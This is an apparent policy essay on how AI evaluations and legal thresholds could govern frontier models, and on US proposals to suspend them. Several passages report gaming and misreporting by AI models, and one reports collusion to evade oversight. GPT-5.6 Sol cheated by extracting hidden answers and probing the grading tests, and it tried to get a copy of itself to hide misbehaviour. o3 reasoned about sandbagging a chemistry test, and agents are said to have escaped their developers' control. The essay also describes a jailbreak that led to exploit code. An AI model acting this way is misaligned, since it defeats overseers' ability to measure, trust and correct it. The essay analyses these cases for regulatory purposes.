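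Elicitation can decide the result on its own. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing each hacking task on any one attempt. With one attempt per task, it should score about 30%, below the limit of 50%. If testers allow ten attempts and count a task as complete after any success, the expected score is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

The relevant figure depends on the attacker. A criminal trying to guess a way into a computer can often try ten times, but someone handling a dangerous substance may not survive the first mistake. Hardware and software settings can matter too, and the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* publishes its own because they may affect coding scores.

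The rule on repeated tests is just as important. If a model that ought to fail has a 20% chance of passing by luck, a developer allowed five attempts has a 67% chance of passing at least once. The law should therefore require developers to register each test in advance and report every result.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and an invented limit of 24 hours

METR gives a model software tasks, records how long each takes a skilled person, and estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. This length is called the model's 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that METR used more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

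METR (2026) reported on 26 June that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted programs designed to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to mark its work.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the time horizon in two other ways. Suppose a law barred the release of any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. The last three columns show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under different rules of proof:

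| Treatment of cheating | Estimate (95% interval) | Only the estimate counts | Developer must show it is under 24 hours | Regulator must show it is over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Discarded | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Success | More than 270 hours (no interval given) | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The model is the same in every row, so a legislature could ban it or allow it by choosing a scoring rule. Even if everyone agreed to count cheating as failure, the verdict would depend on who bears the burden of proof, because the interval of 5 to 40 hours includes the limit of 24 working hours. That limit is also longer than the longest tasks that Transformer describes, so testers would have to extrapolate.

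Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to find out whether a model can do honest software work. It is a strange rule for a limit on danger, because a model that breaks into the marking system gets a lower score and looks safer. But counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. It would probably be better to treat the test as invalid once cheating passes a set rate, and to keep the stricter safeguards in place until somebody has run a better test. METR thinks that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats, so the law would need to control those too.

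METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. Experts can reasonably draw conclusions from such evidence, but it would be much harder to defend in court as proof that a model had crossed a legal limit.

### Bad questions and real-world help

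The tasks themselves may be faulty. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems taken from real projects, and developers used it widely to compare models. A model has to fix a bug in a program without seeing the tests that will check its work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test rejected correct programs unless they used a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

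That percentage is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If all 82 were impossible to solve from the instructions, a model could score above about 84% only by guessing what the instructions left out or recalling memorized answers. OpenAI found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce the original solution or details of the problem text for at least some tasks. If the law had set a limit of 90% on this benchmark, whether a model reached it might therefore have depended more on exposure to the answers than on programming ability.

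In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it later audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct work and others accept incomplete work, so adding a fixed correction to the score would not solve the problem. A legislature that had followed the February advice would soon have had a faulty test in its statute. Legislatures should instead give a regulator the power to replace tests quickly.

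Even a test with perfect questions can fail to predict what people will do with a model. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted biological procedures similar to those needed to produce a virus from genetic material. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others only the internet. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others.

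These models had done well on written biology tests, so the result is a reason not to treat such scores as a direct measure of danger. But it doesn't show that the models were useless. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Only about nine people completed the full sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect.

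The trial also ran from June to August 2025, and developers had released better models before the results came out. A trial like this is too slow to repeat before every release, but a regulator could use occasional trials to learn which cheap written tests predict how much a model helps people in practice, and then base its thresholds on those tests.

### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. Special training reduced the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often included statements that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

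During a chemistry test, o3 came across information that a model might not be released if it did too well. It then reasoned that it should get enough questions wrong to stay below 50%. The scenario was artificial and does not show how often models would do the same elsewhere. But a law that bars release above a published score would create the same situation in reality, and models might learn about the law from their training data.

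METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the problem has persisted. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment". OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught such open misconduct, but said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

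Volkswagen's software was designed to detect a test, and it stayed in the cars as evidence. An AI model, however, can learn to behave differently in tests without anybody intending it, since training rewards whatever scores well and tests often contain artificial details. Investigators may therefore have no separate piece of code to find. A model may also recognise a test that nobody has used before, whereas Volkswagen's software recognised only particular driving patterns.

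The penalties need to differ too. A heavy fine can deter a car company from installing a defeat device, but a fine for learned behaviour can at most make the developer look harder for the problem, and it might discourage them from recording what they find. It would make more sense to punish developers for failing to look or for hiding the results. Developers can still cheat much as Volkswagen did, for example by secretly training a model on the official test questions, and the law should treat that as deliberate fraud.

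### Making a threshold harder to beat

An obvious response is to keep the tests secret and vary them. The EPA took a step toward this in September 2015, when it told manufacturers that it would add tests designed to find defeat devices, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method that lets outsiders look for suspicious changes in a car's emissions without reading its software.

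Secret tests would stop models from memorising the answers, but models could still detect that they were being tested. Secrecy also makes errors in the tests harder to find. OpenAI's auditors could check SWE-bench because they could read its questions and marking rules. A regulator could let independent experts inspect the tasks under a duty of confidentiality, then publish old tasks once it stops using them.

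Looking inside a product can reveal more than another test. Contag and colleagues found defeat devices by analysing software, which they say is at least a hundred times faster than testing cars on rollers. For AI, testers can read a model's reasoning, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, or study its internal activity. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes suppressing internal activity associated with recognising a test, after which the model behaved worse in some cases. This is evidence that ordinary tests can make a model look better than it is, but researchers can't yet be sure they have found and suppressed all the relevant activity.

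A safety margin also helps, up to a point. Suppose danger begins at a time horizon of 24 hours. When METR counted cheating as failure, the top of its interval was about 3.5 times its estimate, so a legal limit of about 7 hours would allow for that much statistical error. But counting cheating as success makes the estimate at least 24 times as high. To allow for that difference, the limit would have to fall to about one hour, and it would then apply to many much weaker models. Legislators therefore need to settle the scoring rule first and use the margin for the remaining uncertainty.

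The last reply is to keep checking after release, as the European governments did with cars. By the rule of three, somebody would need to check about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a million. That is far too many for most tests before release, but a popular AI service could reach that number quickly, and automated monitors could check the conversations if they can recognise the failure. Real users also make requests that testers did not think of. Monitoring is much weaker for a model that people run on their own computers, because the developer can't see the conversations, and it comes too late if the first failure is a catastrophe.

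## Proposals to let the US government block an AI model

If a test or monitoring system reveals a serious danger in an AI model, someone needs the power to take the model out of use. Congress has not passed a law giving the US government that power, but in June 2026 the government stopped two models by treating access to them as an export.

### The June suspension

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had launched days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to make sure it complied.

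The order was based on export controls, which the Commerce Department administers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls it the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. Giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even in the United States, so the order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

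The evidence concerned a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. TechCentral reports that Amazon researchers had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says they did this simply by asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The model found weaknesses and in one case wrote code to exploit them. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details, officials offered only verbal evidence, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

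Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and working exploit code sounds worse than the "minor" findings the company described. But the administration gave no public explanation, as the Cato Institute pointed out, so outsiders couldn't compare the two accounts.

Anthropic got the restrictions on its models lifted by negotiating, in a process that it said had no rules or protocol. The government lifted them on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. A court would probably have been little help in that time, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual authority for such orders, exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for challenging a government agency.

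Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block models, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers could release almost no models, because nobody knows how to prevent every jailbreak. That seems right, and a sensible rule would have to take into account what the jailbreak lets people do and whether they could already do it with another model.

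### Voluntary review

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to set up a voluntary review. Developers would give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

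*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House intended to keep the resulting framework secret. De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release, but wants it to publish the thresholds that trigger a review. Officials did this for decades under export rules for encryption, publishing the key lengths that triggered a review while keeping their assessment methods classified.

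Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the review is voluntary. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, warned that classified testing could become a licensing system in practice (quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). There were signs of this within weeks, when OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 for its first two weeks. De Mooy thinks developers probably cooperated because resisting would be worse for them. That would have been a reasonable judgment after the June suspension.

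The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary and not legally enforceable. Six technology companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, and the Associated Press reported this as an agreement to "self-police".

In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of reviewer, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI developers would pay for the reviewer, but most of its board would be independent technical experts. It would test models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and for deception. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

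The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set up a similar body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, replied that international standards bodies in finance worked because breaking their rules carried penalties. If compliance is voluntary, he said, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard". Hassabis's second stage would answer this objection only if a government made the tests compulsory. He did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. TechCentral adds that the body would leave the government's export powers intact, so officials could still do what they did in June.

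### The proposals side by side

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June for an agency like the FAA, with legal power to stop unsafe models. According to Financial Express, he wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a computing threshold in four areas: cyberattack, biological threats, loss of control, and the ability to speed up research that makes the other risks worse.

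OpenAI asked for less in its June blueprint, which supported compulsory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models, but said the office should recommend safeguards rather than approve or block releases. By September the company was asking for mandatory national rules and common standards for when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). That request did not specify which official could stop a particular model.

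Three legislative proposals followed. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. In October Politico revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. In November Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA).

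| Proposal | Which models | Who tests | What can stop a model | Who decides | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Those the government's framework covers | A government group led by the NSA | Nothing in the order | The developer | Up to 30 days' access |
| Hassabis's body | Frontier models from any country, open or closed | The body, with developers' money | Failing the tests, once they are compulsory | The body, with enforcement unsettled | Up to 30 days before release |
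| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Licensed verifiers hired by the largest developers | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards | Orders last 45 days, then 90 |
| Anthropic's draft | The most powerful models | Registered evaluators whom developers may pay | An imminent risk above a set size | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Evaluators report such a risk within 72 hours |
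| American AI Security Act | Those that Commerce's rules will cover | The NSA | Failure to carry out the NSA's recommendations | The NSA | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |

Of the three bills, only the American AI Security Act makes a release wait for a government review. It resembles approval regulation, except that a developer may release its model if the government misses the deadline, according to MeriTalk. American drug law had the same default between 1938 and 1962. The rule stops an agency from blocking a product by doing nothing, but it also means that an understaffed agency lets models through without judging them. Congress would need to base the deadline on how many NSA staff can do the reviews, and pause it while a developer withholds information.

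The other two bills let developers release models without prior approval, but let the government intervene, before or after release, if it finds a serious enough danger. This approach works badly for models that people can download because, as TechCentral notes, no authority can recall a model once its weights are public.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it and tell the Commerce Department about any critical safety incident within 72 hours. A "large" developer, one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and earned more than $50 million, must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion of revenue,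 must hire a licensed verifier.

The verifier has a harder job than the auditor because it must judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough. The verifier can see unredacted records and interview staff, and it reports at least every six months to the developer and the government at the same time. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

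The bill tells verifiers what "good enough" means. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. This is weaker than ALARP, the British standard. Suppose a model should bring $500 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is

0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion,

so the model meets the standard. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $50 billion of expected harm, and ALARP would almost certainly require it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could leave it out. The comparison also invites optimism, since developers know much more about a model's likely revenue than about its chance of causing a disaster.

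An unfavorable report does not automatically lead to changes either. The bill fines a developer that refuses to hire a verifier or respond to the verifier's findings, but later regulations would determine when the developer must make the corrections.

The power to stop a model is separate. If the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk, the order can suspend a model's development, release or internal use, and can apply to only some users or purposes. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the steps:

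1. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
2. The provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making new findings.
3. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.
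4. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer has met its conditions or the risk has passed.

The penalty for breaking an order is up to $10 million a day for each violation. This procedure would have given Anthropic nearly everything it lacked in June, including written reasons and a hearing. If the evidence was as Anthropic describes it, the government would probably have lost.

The bill makes this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But the June directive cited national security, and a future administration could argue that a similar export order has a different purpose and falls outside the rule. Anthropic's draft appears stricter here. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, it bars every department, agency and officer except Commerce from suspending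 a model's development, release or internal use, and requires Commerce to ask a judge.

Requiring a judge's permission protects a developer from an arbitrary order, but it slows the government down in an emergency. Judges can issue temporary orders in less time than the Hugging Face attack lasted, but only if officials can quickly turn technical evidence into a legal case. The FRONTIER Act's approach, in which the government acts first and must defend its decision soon afterward, seems better suited to a fast-moving accident.

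### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft use SB 53's measure of catastrophe, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. Anthropic's draft counts only harm from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control. The FRONTIER Act's list is longer and includes chemical and nuclear weapons.

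Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that, under the bill, the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, no known incident of 2026 came near the bill's threshold, although AI agents repeatedly got out of their developers' control that year.

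Supporters can answer that the threshold applies to what a model might do, so officials don't have to wait for 50 casualties. Officials could treat a small break-in as evidence that the next one might be enormous. Other laws also cover lesser harms. Shutting down a product that hundreds of millions of people use should probably require more than the risk of an ordinary accident.

The word "imminent" is the bigger obstacle. In ordinary English it means the disaster is about to happen. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". Read literally, these definitions would let the Secretary act on a serious risk that exists now, even if the harm might be a year away. A developer would surely argue for the narrower, ordinary meaning in court, and Congress could settle which meaning applies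 in one sentence.

Neither "foreseeable" nor "material" says how probable the catastrophe must be. If a judge wanted it to be more likely than not, the government could not stop a model with a 10% chance of causing one. Ten such models would have a

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

chance of at least one catastrophe between them, if the risks were independent. A bill that gave even a rough probability would be much easier to apply.

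The FRONTIER Act does better at collecting warnings. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm. A loss of control counts by itself, so OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach. The analysis also criticizes the bill because the government could "see a lot, but still only act on large events". This is fair, although the government can also order an extra assessment after an incident. A power to impose temporary limits after a smaller incident, such as cutting a model's internet access during tests, would largely solve this problem.

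### Developers choosing their own testers

Both bills let developers pay the people who judge them. The cases of Boeing's employees and the Nimrod's independent adviser showed the risks of this arrangement. Anthropic's draft forbids payment that depends on the result. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for yearly audits and requires the Commerce Department to write conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers.

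Banning developers from paying for a good result does not remove the pressure on verifiers to give one, because a developer can still hire a different verifier next time. Only a few companies are large enough to need a verifier, so losing one client could ruin a verifier's business.

The FRONTIER Act includes safeguards against verifiers' conflict of interest. A verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, and Congress's auditor would report every year on whether the verification industry is still independent. But the bill also makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they are guilty of wilful misconduct. Few firms might take the work without immunity, but granting it leaves the threat of losing a licence as the main deterrent to poor verification. The bill would address the conflict of interest more directly if the Commerce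 Department assigned verifiers and collected the fees.

Government testers avoid the problem altogether. Gottheimer argues that private organisations also lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government testers. His argument is reasonable for weapons, where the most important test questions may be secret. But the NSA would judge models without much public scrutiny, and its expertise is stronger in computer security than in biology.

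### Who should hold the power

Ball opposes licensing even though he thinks AI needs some regulation. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that a single licensing body could not understand all the risks of such a general technology and would face political pressure from both the AI industry and its enemies. He calls licensing "too deep a concentration of power". He would have private organisations check developers' safety claims and government agencies run specialised tests for national security risks.

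The June suspension supports his worry about politics. The administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, and the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that officials could now use export controls against any company that became "inconvenient". But the suspension also weakens the case for giving the government no formal power, because officials already have an informal one, with no published standard and no quick appeal. A statute with a narrow trigger, written reasons and an expiry date would leave them with less discretion than they have now, provided that it also stopped them from using export controls to block models.

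Ball's alternative also leaves open who decides what happens when a private verifier finds something alarming and the developer disagrees. A government answerable to voters and courts is a better choice than the developer.

A different complaint is that the companies are writing their own rules. Wheeler said that a process limited to them "solves the companies' problems while giving governments cover". Anthropic's draft is the clearest example, since Anthropic would be one of the few companies the law covered. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that officials had asked what the company's published ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what the company wanted.

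thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that a draft like this becomes the starting point for bargaining, so it shows what a company will settle for. This is persuasive, and comparing the texts is more useful than guessing at motives. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

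Companies can also influence a bill by withholding support. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had been working on their own draft. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a report from unnamed sources that disagreements with Anthropic had put the draft on hold. The dispute was apparently over giving the Commerce Department lasting powers to seek court orders. The evidence is thin, but if the report is right, the power to block models was harder to agree on than disclosure.

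### Overriding state law

Companies want a federal law partly because it could replace state laws. In June, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would have frozen many state powers over AI. The broadest part of the freeze would have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal plan for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the freeze.

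The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, as California, New York and Illinois do. It would leave general laws alone, so states could probably still sue under them, as California did in November over OpenAI's escaped agents. thezvi reports that Florida's attorney general has also asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until outsiders have approved its guardrails. The Act would also let state attorneys general receive the federal reports and sue over violations. Anthropic's draft would override state rules on the same three subjects. After the criticism, Cimino said the company would revise it to leave states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and making sure developers can shut their models down.

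A single national rule saves developers from filing similar reports in several states, and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers go beyond anything the states require. But states could no longer correct a weak federal rule. SB 53 missed the most important incident of its first year, but California can amend it in a single legislative session. Congress had passed no frontier AI law by then. A federal minimum that states may exceed would keep most of the benefit, though developers would still face differences between states.

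### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The FRONTIER Act has been in committee since July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first.

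Trahan is already rewriting the proposal. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal law, and would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

She would then need Republican votes from elsewhere. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so if every Democrat supported it, four Republicans would have to join them. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks this is probably achievable. Trump could still veto the bill, and he has dismissed calls to slow AI development as "negative forces". Overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

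Wiblin expects a bill weak enough to win those votes might not be worth much. He suggests starting with measures that both parties like, such as protecting model weights from theft, and attaching other measures to bills the government needs to function. He is less sure about whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and "kill switches" for AI models, but thinks they might attract enough support to survive a veto. A kill switch ensures that a developer can turn its model off, but Congress would still have to decide who can order the developer to use it.

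## What a frontier AI regime of this kind would require

Even if Congress gave officials the power to stop a model, they might not be able to tell which models to stop. In most older industries, a company has to prove a fairly specific claim to someone who can evaluate it before taking a step that is hard to reverse. The table compares those requirements with the ones California and the European Union now place on AI developers.

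| Regime | What the company must show | Who judges it | Before which step | Main evidence | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic release reports | How much it released | Anyone who reads the figures | None | The company's own figures | None |
| Diesel cars | Exhaust below a limit | EPA, or European authorities | Sale | Laboratory test, plus a road test in Europe | Refuse a certificate |
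| North Sea platforms | Risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | HSE | Production, and any material change | Safety case and independent checks of equipment | Refuse to accept the safety case |
| Nimrod aircraft | Acceptable safety | The Ministry of Defence, which also owned the aircraft | None, as it was already flying | Safety case that nobody checked properly | None outside the Ministry |
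| British reactors | Risks as low as reasonably practicable | ONR | Operation, and restart after maintenance if ONR requires it | Safety case with accident frequencies | Withhold consent or order a shutdown |
| American reactors | Compliance with design and quality rules | NRC | Construction and operation | Safety analysis, quality records and inspections | Refuse a licence or order a shutdown |
| Airliners | Worse failures are rarer | FAA, partly through the manufacturer's employees | Passenger service | Analysis and tests | Refuse a certificate or ground the fleet |
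| Medicines | The drug works and is safe enough for its stated use | FDA | Human trials, then sale | Trials on people | Halt a trial, refuse approval or withdraw it |
| Frontier AI in California | It follows its own framework | The public and the attorney general | None, though a report is due at release | The developer's own tests | None in SB 53 |
| Frontier AI in the EU | It has reduced risks to a level it can justify | The AI Office | None | The developer's tests, usually with an outside evaluation | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

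California's approach resembles toxic release reporting more than the regulation of oil platforms. The EU's power to recall a model is nearly as strong as the FDA's power over a drug, but developers don't have to wait for a decision before releasing a model, so officials have to find any danger themselves.

A regulator with strong power to stop a product can still approve an unsafe one. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it accepted a wrong assumption about pilots. Regimes that work reasonably well also depend on several other conditions, and AI meets some of them much better than others.

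### How far AI meets the conditions

People need to agree on the hazards before they can judge whether a safety argument covers them. For AI, they are fairly close to agreement. The EU lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 names the same four areas. People still disagree about some less central hazards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent assessment of AI companies, includes emotional dependence on AI and help with self-harm, which the Californian and New York laws leave out.

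AI lacks an agreed scale for these hazards. American nuclear facilities and biological laboratories fall into official levels, each with its own safeguards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that government agencies write a similar scale for AI within six months. The agencies could probably agree on the wording in that time, but finding tests that reliably put a model at the right level would take longer.

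Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. British nuclear inspectors and the FAA publish figures for this, but the AI laws contain none. A legislature could set a figure, but no developer could yet show that its model met it.

Showing this would require a tested account of how failures arise, which is where AI is furthest behind. Engineers know that tanks burst because of corrosion, excess pressure or bad welds, and they can measure all three. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways in which training makes a model deceptive. The FAA approves flight software without an estimated failure rate, but the software's developers trace each requirement to particular lines of code, and a trained model has no such lines. For now, a frontier safety case has to rely mostly on containment, monitoring and tests. These can provide much stronger support for a claim that a model will not escape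 from a particular computer system than for a claim that it is harmless.

The remaining conditions depend more on law than on science:

- Independent access. The EU can demand it, and has started to use its powers. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, about subjects including security and outside evaluations, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) describes. In the United States, outside assessors mostly see what a developer agrees to show them.
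- Accident data. AI may do better here than nuclear power, because agents have escaped their controls often enough for a regulator to count the cases and compare developers. But developers have to report escapes that hurt nobody, and SB 53 exempts most of those.
- Re-approval after changes. An oil company must get a material change accepted first. For AI, Brundage and colleagues point out that a new tool, a looser filter or a different instruction to the model can change the risk while the model itself stays the same. They want an assessor's conclusions to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true.
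- Penalties for concealment. The EU can fine a developer for a misleading answer, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The penalty for hiding an incident should be much larger than any penalty for the incident, or an honest report becomes a bad bargain for the developer.

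The older industries can still be useful guides despite these gaps. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that learning why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful.

### Staff and money

All of this requires people who can judge whether an argument is sound. The figures below for the older regulators are approximate and date from about 2024, before the 2025 staff cuts.

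| Body | Size | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | More than 18,000 staff; about $7 billion a year | Regulates medicines, medical devices and much of the food supply |
| FAA's safety branch | More than 7,000 staff; about $1.7 billion | Oversees aircraft, airlines and pilots |
| NRC | About 2,800 staff; about $950 million | Regulates reactors and other civilian nuclear materials |
| UK AI Security Institute | Roughly $60–80 million | Tests frontier models, with no power to regulate them |
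| US AI institute | $10 million | Tests frontier models, with no power to regulate them |
| EU AI Office | About 145 staff, some 35 to 38 of them on the most powerful models | Enforces the AI Act against developers |

The British figure is a range because the sources differ. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the UK institute almost six times the American institute's funding and more than three times its staff, while Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the British budget at about eight times the American one.

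These comparisons are a little unfair, because the older regulators oversee far more companies and products. But $10 million is only about three times what New York budgeted for restaurant grading. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Representative Obernolte thinks the American institute needs closer to $100 million. His own bill, however, offers $20 million. Even $100 million would be about a tenth of the NRC's budget.

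The EU has stronger powers but not many more people to use them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit for the most powerful models. The NRC has about three times as many resident inspectors alone, with two for each of about 54 American plants. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report, says the EU unit will probably need more than 150 people and blames the shortage on fixed EU salaries, which compete badly with AI companies' pay. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, and the official who took over in January 2026 had no direct experience of AI safety.

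The American institute's biggest problem is its lack of authority and independence, which more money would not solve. Transformer describes its technical staff as some of the best in Washington, but neither officials nor companies have to act on their findings. The staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June suspension, with little effect on the decision. The White House removed one director after four days, and the institute stopped publishing its assessments in June. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent leader. Former officials told the Associated Press that its managers had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. An agency in that position would struggle to refuse or clear a model against the president's wishes.

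### Five years or seven weeks

British regulators took about five years, from 2017 to 2022, to assess the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design. AI models that have led the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group, have stayed in first place for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, about 37 models could take the lead during a five-year assessment.

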